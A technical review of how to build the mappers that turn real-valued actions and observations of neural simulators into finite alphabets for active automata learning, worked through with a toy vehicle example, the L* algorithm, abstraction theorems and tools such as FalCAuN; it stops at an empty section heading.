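# Choosing input and output alphabets when learning automata from continuous neural systems

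## Learning a finite automaton from a system with continuous inputs and outputs

Automata learning methods build a finite state machine that behaves like a given system. In active automata learning, an algorithm sends the system sequences of inputs, records the outputs, and works out from them which states the system must have, without needing the source code. *Model Learning* (Vaandrager, 2017) reviews the use of automata learning on bank cards, internet protocols and old control software, where it has helped find several security flaws. The resulting machine is usually small enough for a person to read and for a program to check exhaustively.

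Neural networks that simulate or steer machines seem like good candidates for automata learning, since nobody can read their behaviour from their weights. But their inputs and outputs are real numbers, while automata learning needs a short list of input symbols and a short list of output symbols, called the input and output alphabets. Someone has to decide which actions count as the same input and which observations count as the same output. A poor choice can make learning too slow to be practical, or produce an automaton that is useless for answering the engineer's question.

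### Neural simulators and controllers as black boxes

A neural simulator is a trained network that takes the current state or recent history and an action, and returns the next observation. Roboticists usually call it a world model. According to the survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), one of its main uses is to replace the environment, so that engineers can train or test a robot's control policy without the robot.

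In *Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained a neural network to simulate ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Fifty times a second, the network takes the last 32 observations and actions and predicts the next observation. Each observation is a vector of 45 real numbers that describe the motion of the body, the direction of gravity, and the position, velocity and torque of twelve joints. Each action is a vector of twelve real numbers, one target position per joint. For longer simulations, they feed each prediction back in as though it were a measurement. *BWM* (2026) has the same structure, with camera images as observations and real-valued pose commands for a robot arm as actions.

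Active learning also needs a reset, because its queries have to be independent of one another (Ali, Sun and Zhao, *Model Learning*, 2019). Li and colleagues note that automating the reset on hardware would take a separate recovery policy to bring the robot back to its initial state. Resetting a simulator, by contrast, takes almost no effort. Li and colleagues start their simulated runs from stored observations, and *WMEval* (2026), a benchmark for world models with continuous controls, starts each run from a given seed frame. If the network reads a history, the reset has to restore the whole window, because two histories with the same last observation can lead to different predictions.

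Classical learning algorithms assume a deterministic system, but the simulation used by Li and colleagues is random. Their network outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian distribution, and the simulation draws the next observation from it, so sending the same actions twice gives two different runs. Taking the mean as the output or fixing the random seed makes the system deterministic, though taking the mean discards the predicted standard deviation.

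A neural controller does the reverse, taking measurements and returning an action. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard test case, an adaptive cruise control. The network has five layers of 20 neurons. Its five real-valued inputs are the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed, and it returns an acceleration every tenth of a second. A feedforward network has no memory, so on its own it would be a one-state machine. The interesting states belong to the car, so the natural black box is the controller and the car together, with a reset that returns both cars to their starting positions. The four tools in the competition do not learn automata but use the network's weights and the equations of motion to compute sets that enclose the states the system can reach.

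### A vehicle and an obstacle

A much smaller system will serve as the running example. A vehicle stands 10 m from an obstacle. At each step the simulator takes an action u, a real number between 0 and 3, which is the distance in metres that the vehicle advances, and returns the new distance to the obstacle:

x′ = x − u

Suppose training went perfectly and the network computes exactly this. Once x is 0 or less, the vehicle has hit the obstacle, and no later action undoes that.

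The output alphabet has three labels: *far* when x is above 5, *near* when x is above 0 and at most 5, and *hit* when x is at most 0. The input alphabet has two symbols: *slow* for any u of at most 1.5, and *fast* for any u above 1.5. The simulator cannot execute "slow", of course, so a translating component, the mapper, has to pick a number. For now let slow always send 1 and fast always send 2. (If the number were free to vary within the symbol, the same sequence of symbols could bring different answers, an effect known as apparent nondeterminism.)

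### Mealy machines and safety properties

The kind of automaton that fits this back-and-forth of actions and observations is the Mealy machine, which answers each input symbol with one output symbol and moves to a next state. In Vaandrager's definition it is a tuple M = (I, O, Q, q₀, δ, λ), where

- I is a finite set of inputs and O a finite set of outputs,
- Q is a finite set of states, and q₀ in Q is the initial state,
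- δ : Q × I → Q gives the next state,
- λ : Q × I → O gives the output.

The output function extends to sequences one symbol at a time, so λ(q, iσ) is λ(q, i) followed by λ(δ(q, i), σ). Two machines are equivalent if they give the same outputs for every input sequence when started from their initial states.

If *slow* moves the vehicle 1 m and *fast* moves it 2 m, the vehicle is a Mealy machine with ten states. Nine of them are the distances from 10 m down to 2 m. The tenth covers both a distance of 1 m and everything after a collision, because in both cases every input produces the output *hit*. In the state for 7 m, *slow* produces *far* (6 m remain) and *fast* produces *near* (5 m remain).

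Engineers usually want such a machine to check a safety property, a requirement whose violation shows up on a finite run and cannot be repaired by anything that happens later. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) define a property P as a safety property if every infinite run that violates P has a finite prefix that no continuation can turn into a run satisfying P. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) use essentially the same definition and call this prefix a "bad prefix".

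"The vehicle never hits the obstacle" is a safety property, and the ten-state machine violates it, since ten slow steps are enough to reach the obstacle. "Hit never comes directly after far" is another, and it holds because no single step reaches the obstacle from more than 5 m away. "The vehicle eventually gets near" is not a safety property, because a vehicle that has stayed far for any number of steps might still approach on the next one. With a deadline it becomes one. For example, six far labels in a row violate "near within six steps" whatever happens next. One of the benchmarks of Sasaki and colleagues requires a small car to reach a target region within 10 seconds. They list this as a reachability specification, but the deadline makes it a safety property too.

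### Queries and the L* table

Most active learners follow a scheme that Dana Angluin published with the L* algorithm in 1987, in which the learner makes two kinds of query to a teacher. In a membership query, the learner asks which outputs a given input sequence produces. In an equivalence query, it submits a complete hypothesis machine, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample, an input sequence for which the outputs of the hypothesis and the system differ.

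To answer a membership query on a simulator, one resets it, sends the input sequence and reads the output labels. An equivalence query can't be answered directly because nobody knows the true machine. In practice, a testing tool runs a finite number of sequences and looks for a disagreement between the learned model and the system. Vaandrager points out that this can never make one sure the model is correct, unless one can assume a bound on the number of states of the system. In an example close to the vehicle, *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) applies L* to a simulated driver. The inputs include headway to the car in front, the outputs include accelerations, and hypotheses are tested by random walks with occasional resets. The driver is a program built in ACT-R, a cognitive architecture, rather than a trained network.

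L* records the answers to its queries in a table. Each row belongs to a prefix, a sequence that brings the system to some state, and each column to a suffix, a sequence that probes that state. Each cell holds the last output after the prefix followed by the suffix. If two prefixes have different rows, they must lead to different states, because some suffix produces a different last output from each. The learner selects a few prefixes and also fills in rows for their one-symbol extensions. The table is closed when every extension has the same row as some selected prefix. The learner can then build a machine with one state per distinct row and, for each selected prefix w and symbol a, an arrow labelled a from the row of w to the row of wa. Angluin's version also requires consistency, a condition that matters when two selected prefixes have equal rows. *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but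 Inductive Teacher* (Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot, 2026) describes a version that never selects two such prefixes and so doesn't need this condition.

For the vehicle, the learner starts with the empty prefix ε and the suffixes slow and fast. From 10 m, the two suffixes end at 9 and 8 m. After one slow step they end at 8 and 7 m, and after one fast step at 7 and 6 m. The output is far at all of these distances, so the three rows are identical, the table is closed, and the first hypothesis has a single state that always outputs far. A model checker applied to this hypothesis would prove that the vehicle never hits anything.

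Testing refutes it. The sequence fast, fast, fast leaves the vehicle at 4 m, which is near. To use the counterexample, Stan and colleagues follow a method due to Rivest and Schapire: replace longer and longer beginnings of the sequence by the selected prefix that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, and find where the last output changes. Replacing the first fast by ε leaves fast, fast, which ends at 6 m and gives far. So the suffix "fast, fast" separates the state after one fast step from the initial state, and it becomes a new column:

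| Prefix | slow | fast | fast, fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | far | far | far |
| slow | far | far | near |
| fast | far | far | near |

So far the learner has selected only the prefix ε, and neither of the other two rows matches the row for ε. The learner therefore selects one of those two prefixes, say fast, which gives a second state. It then fills in the rows for fast-slow and fast-fast and repeats the process. If the tests are good enough, it ends with the ten states.

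### Why the alphabet has to be finite

Ali and colleagues assume that a finite automaton can model the system, that the alphabet is fixed and known to the learner, and that a teacher knows the system. The procedure fails if the inputs or outputs are raw real numbers. Each selected prefix needs one extended row per input action, so if u could take any value in [0, 3], the empty prefix alone would need infinitely many rows. The learner also decides whether two prefixes lead to the same state by checking whether their rows are equal, so if the cells held distances, nearly every new distance would count as a new state. A trained network would make this worse, because prefixes that should lead to the same state could get different rows. A step of 1 followed by a step of 2 should leave the vehicle in the same place as a 2 followed by a 1, but the network might return 7.002 m in one case and 6.999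 m in the other.

*Active Learning of Symbolic Mealy Automata* (2025) argues that classical algorithms are too restrictive for real systems for this reason. It instead allows a transition to be labeled with a condition on the input rather than a single symbol.

Rounding makes both alphabets finite, but it is expensive. Let k be the number of input symbols, n the number of states and m the length of the longest counterexample. L#, the algorithm introduced in *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (2021), needs O(kn² + n log m) membership queries and at most n − 1 equivalence queries, which equals the best known bound. The kn² term comes from comparing states under every symbol, and the logarithm from a binary search through each counterexample. Wissmann (2026), in *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning*, gives a computer-checked proof of an explicit version,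 with at most

(k + 1) · n · (n + 1) + (n + 1) · ⌈log₂ m⌉ + 1

queries. For the vehicle with two symbols and ten states, and counterexamples of up to 100 symbols, that comes to 408. Now round the actions to tenths of a metre instead and keep the three output labels. There are 31 actions, from 0 to 3.0, and 101 states, one for each tenth of a metre plus one for the collision. The bound rises to 330,379. Most of the increase comes from the states: finer actions reach more distinct distances, and the number of states enters squared.

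A large input alphabet can add more work to testing than to learning. Vaandrager notes that if the hypothesis still lacks d states, the tests must in the worst case contain every input sequence of length d, and k input symbols give kᵈ such sequences. With three states missing, that is 8 sequences for the two-symbol vehicle and 29,791 for the 31-symbol one. His rule of thumb in 2017 was that learning is practical only below about 100 inputs. Dividing the ANYmal D action vector into just three settings per joint would give 531,441 inputs. The learner also needs the counterexamples that testing supplies. Wissmann proves that, for automata that simply accept or reject a sequence, no algorithm can learn with polynomially many queries if equivalence queries return only yes or no.

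All this favours using few symbols, but too few will hide behaviour. *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning* (Ayoughi, Jodat and colleagues, 2026) describes both problems in a network intrusion detector that reads the number of traffic flows. Coarse intervals merge traffic conditions to which the detector responds differently, and fine ones produce a needlessly complicated machine. The paper uses a decision tree to choose the cuts, which fell at 454 and 3,500 flows in a simplified version of the model. Across the detector and an aircraft autopilot, the resulting machines had on average 49.20% fewer states and transitions than machines built on experts' intervals, and 41.71% higher accuracy. They were learned from recorded runs and not from queries, so I would not expect those figures to carry over directly to active learning, but the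 disadvantage of choosing the intervals by hand is fairly large.

Placing a translator between the learner and the system came from work on communication protocols, where the set of possible messages is practically infinite. Aarts (2009), in *Inference and Abstraction of Communication Protocols*, proposed an abstraction mapping to shrink this set. Vaandrager describes a similar component that Cho and colleagues put between their learner and the servers of a botnet. It turned symbols into valid network messages and the replies back into symbols.

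## The mapper between learner and neural system

Aarts, Jonsson and Uijen gave this translator a formal definition and a name, the mapper. Aarts, Heidarian and colleagues (2012), in *Automata Learning Through Counterexample Guided Abstraction Refinement*, use a slightly more general version. For them, a mapper is a tuple A = (I, O, R, r₀, δ, X, Y, abstr), where

- I and O are the sets of concrete inputs and outputs, which are disjoint and may be infinite,
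- R is a set of mapper states, and r₀ in R is the initial one,
- δ : R × (I ∪ O) → R gives the next mapper state after each concrete input or output,
- X and Y are the finite sets of input symbols and output labels,
- abstr : R × (I ∪ O) → X ∪ Y gives each concrete input a symbol in X and each concrete output a label in Y.

For the vehicle, I is the interval from 0 to 3, O is the set of real numbers, X is {slow, fast} and Y is {far, near, hit}. I and O must be disjoint, so an action of 2 and a distance of 2 count as different elements. The mapper needs only one state, because abstr only compares an action with 1.5, or a distance with 5 and 0.

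The function abstr only maps numbers to symbols. It turns an action of 1.7 into fast, but does not specify which number to send when the learner selects fast. All the actions that share a symbol form a cell, and the mapper may send any of them. Always sending the same representative, such as 2 for fast, is an extra decision that matters a lot.

### One query, step by step

Suppose the mapper is in state r and the learner sends the input symbol x.

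1. The mapper picks a concrete action i with abstr(r, i) = x, sends it to the simulator and moves to state r′ = δ(r, i).
2. The simulator returns a concrete observation o.
3. The mapper sends the learner the label abstr(r′, o) and moves to state r″ = δ(r′, o).

If no action has the symbol x in state r, the mapper sends nothing to the simulator and returns a special output ⊥ ("undefined"). On a reset, the mapper goes back to r₀ and passes the reset on to the simulator.

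Say the vehicle is 7 m from the obstacle and the learner sends fast. If the mapper picks 1.7, the simulator returns 5.3 and the learner receives far. If the mapper picks 2, the simulator returns 5 and the learner receives near. The learner never receives any of these numbers.

For the ANYmal D network, the mapper would have to turn a symbol like "walk forward" into a vector of joint targets. Each prediction covers so little time that a useful symbol would probably have to stand for many steps.

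### Abstraction and concretization

From the learner's side, the mapper and the system together behave like a single machine with the small alphabets X and Y. Aarts and colleagues call this machine the abstraction of the system M via the mapper A, and write it α_A(M). Its states are pairs (q, r) of a system state and a mapper state. Whenever M can go from q to q′ with input i and output o, and the mapper goes from r to r′ on i and then to r″ on o, the abstraction has a transition

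(q, r) → (q′, r″) with input abstr(r, i) and output abstr(r′, o).

If no concrete action has the symbol x in state r, the abstraction answers x with ⊥ and stays where it is.

This definition covers every action in a cell, not just the representative. From 6 m, a slow action below 1 m leaves the vehicle far, and one between 1 m and 1.5 m leaves it near. The abstraction therefore has two transitions for slow at 6 m, one with output far and one with output near. The ten-state machine from the previous section has only the transition with output near, because its slow action is always exactly 1 m.

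Concretization goes the other way. It takes a learned machine H with symbols and labels and produces a machine γ_A(H) with concrete actions and observations. Its states are pairs (r, h) of a mapper state and a state of H. In such a state it allows action i with observation o if H has a transition from h whose symbol and label match i and o. So if H answers fast with near, the concretization allows any action above 1.5 together with any distance above 0 and up to 5. (If H produces a label that no concrete output has, the concretization outputs ⊥.)

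The main theorem connects the two operators. An observation of a machine, in the technical sense, is an input sequence together with an output sequence that the machine can produce for it. Write M₁ ≤ M₂ if every observation of M₁ is also an observation of M₂. Then:

**If α_A(M) ≤ H, then M ≤ γ_A(H).**

If the learned machine H contains everything the learner could see of the system, then its concretization contains everything the system can do. Any run of the vehicle is a sequence of numerical actions and distances. Replacing each number with its matching symbol or label gives a sequence that the abstraction can produce, by definition. If H contains the abstraction, then H can produce this sequence too. The concretization allows every run whose symbols and labels H can produce, so it allows the original run.

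For example, a machine with three states can track just the last label. After far, either symbol may give far or near. After near, either symbol may give near or hit. After hit, the output is always hit. This machine contains the abstraction of the vehicle because no action exceeds 3 m, so the vehicle can't get from above 5 m to 0 in one step. By the theorem, the machine's concretization contains the vehicle. So "hit never comes directly after far" holds for every sequence of actions between 0 and 3, including values that nobody tried. Safety proofs about learned automata rely on this kind of inference.

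The theorem doesn't apply to the ten-state machine, even though that machine looks more precise. In it, the label near always appears at least twice before the first hit. But if the real vehicle receives the actions 2, 2.5, 3 and 3, all of which are fast, the distances are 8, 5.5, 2.5 and −0.5, so the labels are far, far, near, hit. An engineer relying on the ten-state machine would therefore wrongly conclude that the brakes always get two steps of warning.

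One can repair this by using a hypothesis that allows several outcomes for one symbol, as the three-state machine does, or by shrinking I to the numbers 1 and 2. With the smaller I, the ten-state machine contains the abstraction and the theorem holds, but only for a vehicle that never moves by any other distance. That may be fine if the vehicle's controller has only two settings, but it is much less convincing if a neural controller will later send arbitrary real numbers.

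Fixed representatives also make testing less informative. Aarts, Heidarian and Vaandrager point out in *A Theory of History Dependent Abstractions for Learning Interface Automata* that if the mapper always picks the same action for a given symbol and history, the tests may all pass even though the hypothesis differs from the abstraction. With 2 as the only fast action, the sequence fast, fast always gives far at the second step. If the mapper instead draws each fast action uniformly from the cell, the second step gives near whenever the two actions add up to at least 5 m, which happens with probability 2/9.

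The mapper of Aarts and colleagues picks actions at random during testing, though they say more research is needed on whether this is a good way to test. Aarts, Heidarian and Vaandrager prefer to concretize the hypothesis first and compare the result, γ_A(H), directly with the system, using testing tools made for systems with data. They then translate any disagreement back into symbols. This seems attractive for neural simulators, since such a tool could target actions near the edge of a cell.

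### When the result is exact

Containment alone doesn't guarantee a useful model. A one-state machine that can output any label for any input symbol contains every abstraction, but its concretization allows the vehicle to do anything. This raises the question of when the concretization matches the system exactly.

Aarts and colleagues answer this with a condition on the outputs. A mapper is output-predicting if, for every mapper state r and all concrete outputs o and o′,

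abstr(r, o) = abstr(r, o′) implies o = o′.

If a mapper is output-predicting, its state and the label together determine the concrete output. If H is also deterministic, then its concretization γ_A(H) is deterministic, because the action determines the symbol, the symbol determines the label, and the label determines the output. A system contained in γ_A(H) is then equivalent to it, because the system produces at least one output sequence for every input sequence and γ_A(H) allows exactly one.

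A coarse labelling of real-valued observations never meets this condition. There are finitely many labels and infinitely many distances, so in every mapper state at least two distances share a label. The label Far, for example, covers every distance above 5 m. Giving the mapper a memory doesn't help, because the condition has to hold in each mapper state separately. A network actually returns floating-point numbers, of which there are finitely many, so an alphabet with one label per value could meet the condition. But that would defeat the purpose of a coarse labelling, because a single 32-bit number can take about 4.3 billion values and an observation of ANYmal D contains 45 numbers.

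A model of a neural simulator can therefore at best be an over-approximation, which allows every behaviour of the system and possibly more. Even if the vehicle only ever moves by 1 or 2 m, the concretization of the ten-state machine allows the first fast step to end at 5.1 m, 8 m or 400 m, because the mapper labels all three as *far*.

Aarts, Heidarian and Vaandrager call such abstractions "forgetful" and argue that real systems are too complex to do without them. They replace equivalence with a weaker relation, ioco (input-output conformance), which requires that after any run the model allows, the model also allows every output the system can produce next. They let the user supply a learning purpose, an automaton that limits which interactions the learner explores. For the vehicle, a learning purpose could end every query at the first hit, since a network's predictions about what happens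 after a crash are probably not worth learning.

### Mappers that remember

The vehicle's mapper is stateless, so it always gives the same number the same symbol or label. Communication protocols usually need a mapper that keeps state, which Aarts and colleagues illustrate with a small login system. A user registers once with a name i and a password p, both natural numbers, and can then log in with them and log out. The concrete inputs are Register(i, p), Login(i, p) and Logout, and the outputs are OK and NOK.

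A stateless mapper can't handle Login well. If all logins share one symbol, then after Register(5, 7) the learner receives OK when the mapper picks Login(5, 7) and NOK when it picks Login(5, 8). Splitting the pairs into groups in advance doesn't solve the problem, because the right pair depends on what the user registered.

So the mapper has to remember the registration. Its state is a name and password pair, which starts empty and changes only at the first Register. The mapper translates a login that matches the stored pair to CLogin (correct login) and any other login to WLogin. Together with Register and Logout, these make four input symbols, which cover an infinite set of inputs. The answers now depend only on whether the user has yet to register, is logged out or is logged in, so the abstraction is equivalent to a small deterministic machine. If the learner sends CLogin before any registration,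 it receives ⊥, since no login can match an empty pair. Because the labels are the outputs OK and NOK themselves, the mapper is output-predicting, and the concretization gives back the login system exactly, for all names and passwords.

The same idea works on much larger systems. Aarts, Jonsson and Uijen used it to learn a model of part of SIP, a protocol for setting up internet calls. The model has 29 states, 3,741 transitions and 17 variables. An equivalent state machine without variables would have an extremely large number of states.

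Output labels can depend on the history too. Aarts, Heidarian and Vaandrager use the example of a website that sends a temporary password to anyone who has forgotten theirs. The same request can return any of a huge number of passwords, so the site isn't a deterministic Mealy machine. But if the mapper labels them all "temporary password" and stores the one that arrived, the learner receives the same answer every time.

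A random neural simulator, like the one Li and colleagues built for ANYmal D, is harder to make deterministic by labeling its outputs. Two random draws may well get the same label, but the network makes its next prediction from the draw itself, so the two runs can still get different labels a few steps later.

For a continuous counterpart of the login mapper, let the vehicle's mapper remember the last action v, which is the vehicle's speed in metres per step. At the start v is 0. The input symbols now describe the change of speed: *faster* for any action above v, *same* for v itself and *slower* for any action below v. As representatives, the mapper uses v + 1, v and v − 1. A short query then looks like this:

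| Input symbol | v before | Action sent | New distance | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| faster | 0 | 1 | 9 | far |
| faster | 1 | 2 | 7 | far |
| faster | 2 | 3 | 4 | near |
| faster | 3 | none | 4 | ⊥ |
| slower | 3 | 2 | 2 | near |

The symbol faster stands for a different action in each of the first three rows. In the fourth row it stands for no action because the vehicle is already at its top speed, just as CLogin stands for no login before the user has registered.

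The mapper's memory makes the learned machine smaller in the login example, but larger here. The effect of *faster* depends on the speed as well as the distance, so the machine has to keep track of both. With these representatives it has 31 states, compared with ten for *slow* and *fast*. However, the larger machine can be used to study speeding up and braking, which the symbols *slow* and *fast* capture only roughly.

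A mapper can label changes in the observations in the same way. When a new distance arrives, the old one is still in the mapper's state r′, so abstr can compare the two before δ stores the new one. A drop of more than 1.5 m could get the label *closing fast*. Some existing software supports this. FalCAuN, a tool that uses automata learning to look for requirement violations in cyber-physical systems, has a data type for a single time step that can include earlier outputs. Waga's *Class SignalDeriver* documents a component that passes the inputs through unchanged and computes additional output signals from the recorded ones.

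### Who writes mappers today

People mostly write mappers by hand. Ayoughi and colleagues say that in many applications of automata learning, people either assume the abstraction already exists or develop it manually for the system. According to Aarts and colleagues, the manual work on protocols went by trial and error. The learning tool LearnLib crashes if the same abstract sequence gets two different answers, so the researchers ran it until it crashed, changed the mapper and started again.

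For real-valued signals, a handwritten mapper can be very short. FalCAuN's documentation page *Obsolete CLI interface* describes a format with two text files, though newer versions of the tool are mainly meant to be called from a program. The input file lists the values that each input signal may take, and the output file lists the thresholds at which to cut each output signal. The mapper for the vehicle is then the line "1 2" for the actions and the line "0 5 inf" for the distances. The input file contains only representatives. It doesn't specify which other actions, if any, the value 2 stands for, so a user who wants to draw conclusions about actions between 1 and 2 has to justify them separately.

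*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* also uses a hand-chosen alphabet for its simulated driver. The alphabet divides the headway into levels, and an output label can combine the driver's reasoning steps with a number such as −2.

Recent work on black-box checking takes the mapper for granted. Black-box checking alternates between learning a machine, checking it against a specification and testing it against the system. Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking*, evaluate it on 77 benchmarks. They call the mapper an adapter and credit it with making the method scale to realistic applications. But their experiments didn't need a new adapter, because they simulated each system from a state machine learned in earlier projects, as they also did in the preprint *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*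 (2025). Simulation was a sensible choice, since they estimate that the same experiments on real implementations would have taken decades. However, their results, which count queries, leave out the effort of building the adapter.

Pellen and colleagues did not use language models, but suggest that they might help to build adapters. They add that this takes an understanding both of the software and of the level of abstraction that the user wants. A few projects have started to automate parts of the job:

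- *Formal Methods Meet AI Guidance for Correct Software Development* (2026) uses two prompts to a language model to create an alphabet for a web application. The first extracts the possible user interactions from the source code and presents them as a list that a person can edit. The second turns the edited list into input symbols, including the code that carries them out.
- In *Accessible Smart Contracts Verification* (2025), a language model writes a single function of a test adapter, the one that compares the state of the program with the state of the model. This produced a working adapter in all five runs, with two rounds of repair in total, but conventional code generation did most of the work.
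- Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, let a language model label the actions and observations of an AI agent that tries to break into test computers. The model first proposes categories, then merges those with similar meanings, and finally assigns a pair of categories to each step of each recorded run.
- Giraud, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *L-SCALE*, produce output labels without a language model. They record which parts of a program's code run in response to a message, and give two responses the same label if these records are similar enough. How similar they should be depends heavily on the program.

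None of the four put a mapper in front of a neural simulator with real-valued actions, and I doubt any of them would be easy to adapt to one. The source code of a web application lists the actions a user can take, but the weights of a neural simulator don't. Code coverage would hardly help, since a typical network runs almost the same code for every input.

ATLAS comes closest, because the agent it studies is a language model. But it learns from recorded runs, so it mainly needs to map from concrete to abstract, while an active learner also needs a concrete action for every symbol. The frequent commands that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues store for each category of action could serve as representatives. More fundamentally, abstr has to be a function. The procedure doesn't seem to prevent the language model from labelling the same command differently on two occasions with the same history, and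 if that happens, the theorem no longer applies.

The most complete automation is Tomte, a tool that Aarts and colleagues built in 2012. It constructs the whole mapper and refines it whenever the answers conflict. It has worked for SIP and the biometric passport, but it only handles systems that test whether data values are equal and never compute with them. This excludes the vehicle, which subtracts each step from its distance.

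## Turning continuous actions into input symbols

Tomte can't build a mapper for the vehicle, so a person has to choose the input symbols and decide what the mapper sends for each one. The mapper can send the same representative value from the symbol's cell every time, or draw a new number from that cell whenever the learner uses the symbol.

### Representatives or random draws

Suppose *slow* still sends 1 but *fast* now sends 3, the longest step the vehicle can take. The distance still stays a whole number, and before a collision it can only be one of the ten values from 10 down to 1. As with the steps 1 and 2, a distance of 1 m and everything after a collision share one state. No other two distances behave alike, because from d metres the first hit comes after exactly d slow steps. The minimal machine therefore has ten states:

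| Distance | slow | fast |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | far, to 9 | far, to 7 |
| 9 | far, to 8 | far, to 6 |
| 8 | far, to 7 | near, to 5 |
| 7 | far, to 6 | near, to 4 |
| 6 | near, to 5 | near, to 3 |
| 5 | near, to 4 | near, to 2 |
| 4 | near, to 3 | near, to 1 |
| 3 | near, to 2 | hit |
| 2 | near, to 1 | hit |
| 1, or after a hit | hit | hit |

The machine for the representatives 1 and 2 also has ten states, but its output is always near at least twice before the first hit. With 3 in place of 2, the sequence slow, fast, fast, fast takes the vehicle to 9, 6, 3 and 0 m, and the learner receives far, far, near, hit. Changing one representative revealed that the brakes may get only one step of warning.

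Representatives that let the vehicle stop at more positions make the machine bigger. If fast sends 2.5, the vehicle can also stop at half metres, and the minimal machine has 16 states. With 1.5 and 3, both multiples of 1.5, it has only seven. Round values such as 1 and 3 often put the vehicle exactly on 5 m or 0 m, where the label changes, so a trained network that returns 5.001 instead of 5 would produce far instead of near. Moving the two thresholds to 5.5 and 0.5 would leave the ten-state machine unchanged and make it robust to such small errors.

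The mapper could instead draw each action uniformly from its cell. If the learner sends slow four times with the representative 1, the vehicle always ends at 6 m and the last label is far. With random draws, it can end anywhere between 4 and 10 m, and the last label is near in about one run in 120. L* stores only one answer in each table entry. If it sends the sequence once, it will almost certainly record far, and a later answer of near would conflict with that entry.

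Random draws can show the learner anything that the actions in the cell can do, but this may take a lot of repetition. Well-chosen representatives sometimes need less. If *slow* always sent 1.5, four *slow* steps would end in *near* every time. Representatives can also show the single step of warning more reliably. With random draws, four *fast* steps in a row produce *far, far, near, hit* in only about 4% of runs, while the representatives 1 and 3 produce it on every run of *slow, fast, fast, fast*.

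Fixing the random seed at each reset makes the answers repeatable, but the number sent for "fast" then depends on how many symbols came before it. The learned machine therefore has to track the step count as well as the distance, and it describes the system's behavior under only one arbitrary series of draws.

When all members of a cell behave alike, the choice between the two methods makes no difference. Radboud University's *The Mapper* gives an example from the biometric passport, where the command to read a file takes a number from 256 to 511. The researchers knew from the specification that files 257 and 258 become readable after one authentication procedure, file 259 requires a second procedure as well, and the rest are never readable. The 256 numbers therefore fall into three classes, and any member can represent its class.

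For the vehicle, every finite alphabet groups together some actions that can lead to different labels. This is because for any two actions u < v, there is a distance x with u < x ≤ v from which u leaves the vehicle near and v makes it hit.

### Four pedal positions in FalCAuN

Waga (2020) uses only fixed representatives in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking*, the study that introduced FalCAuN. Falsification is the search for an input signal that makes a system violate a requirement. The system tested is a standard Simulink model of a car's automatic transmission, not a neural network. It takes a throttle value between 0 and 100 and a brake value between 0 and 325, and returns the speed, engine rotation and gear.

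FalCAuN's mappers are stateless, and the user chooses them. For the transmission, Waga allows throttle 0 or 100 and brake 0 or 325, which makes four input symbols, including one for both pedals fully pressed. The output labels are the coarsest partition of the outputs compatible with the thresholds in the requirements. One benchmark consists of nine requirements that the speed stay below some limit, with limits from 100 to 120 in steps of 2.5. These requirements need ten speed intervals and no distinction between gears. Every input sequence has 30 symbols, so there are 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible sequences.

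The study compares FalCAuN with Breach, a falsification tool that also sets 30 control points per run but lets each take any floating-point value. Waga notes that this gives Breach a larger search space and that there may be requirements only Breach can falsify. Over ten runs per benchmark, FalCAuN with a genetic algorithm found on average at least as many violated requirements as Breach on all twelve benchmarks and more on four. The widest gap was 6.9 against 2.6 out of nine requirements. FalCAuN had a time limit of four hours for a whole benchmark, while Breach had 15 minutes per requirement.

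Extreme pedal positions can work even for requirements that neither full throttle nor full braking alone would break. One benchmark contains eight requirements that the car violates only by keeping its speed inside a narrow band, in the hardest cases between 53 and 57 for 15 or 20 time units. FalCAuN falsified all eight in every run. It had no moderate throttle setting, so it must have used a sequence of extreme settings. Switching quickly between extremes can stand in for an intermediate value if the system responds slowly enough, as a car does. It wouldn't work for the vehicle in the running example, where each step's input takes full effect.

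With the same four input symbols, the learned machines have between 20 and 1,912 states on average, depending on the benchmark and the testing method. They are only rough models. Waga took ten machines learned for one benchmark and used a model checker to look for violations of four other requirements. It found 34 violations in the machines, but only five occurred when the same inputs were given to the transmission model. In most of the others, the speed came close to the forbidden range without reaching it. An engineer can use such a machine to suggest tests, but should not trust it for requirements that weren't used in learning.

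Waga describes the study's input mapper as very simple and leaves the search for a good one to future work. The mapper remains simple in the current version of the tool, where FalCAuN's *Class InputMapper* documents only fixed numbers, not ranges or random draws.

FalCAuN offers more on the output side. Its *Class OutputMapper* lets a program define the thresholds instead of reading them from a file. The tool also includes output mappers whose abstraction follows the specification.

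In the poster *FalCAuN*, Waga (2024) lists as future directions handling numeric inputs through symbolic automata and testing neural networks. *Active Learning of Symbolic Mealy Automata*, which Waga co-authored, has since presented an algorithm for learning such automata, so users no longer have to set the boundaries between symbols.

### How long to hold an action

An input symbol also needs a duration. In FalCAuN, the user sets the time between samples and the number of samples. For the transmission, the example command in the documentation uses 30 steps of 1.0. Halving the step would allow quicker switching between the pedals, but a drive of the same length would take 60 symbols, and the number of possible sequences would rise from about 10¹⁸ to about 10³⁶.

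A neural simulator has a fixed time step. The ANYmal D network makes 50 predictions a second, so a symbol that holds a set of joint targets for half a second stands for 25 consecutive identical actions. This makes the learner's queries much shorter, but it doesn't reduce the simulation's computation or improve its accuracy, since the network still makes all 25 predictions and feeds each one into the next.

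Holding an action can also hide what happens in between. Suppose the vehicle holds every action for two steps and the mapper labels only the final distance. From 6 m, fast takes the vehicle to 3 m and then to 0. The learner last received far and now receives hit, so the learned machine violates "hit never comes directly after far", although the vehicle passed through near. The mapper can also miss a real violation, which is more dangerous. If a car briefly exceeds a speed limit in the middle of a symbol and slows down before the end, a mapper that reads only the last observation will miss it. The mapper should therefore return either all the labels that occurred during the symbol or the worst of them.

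### Symbols that stand for a sequence of actions

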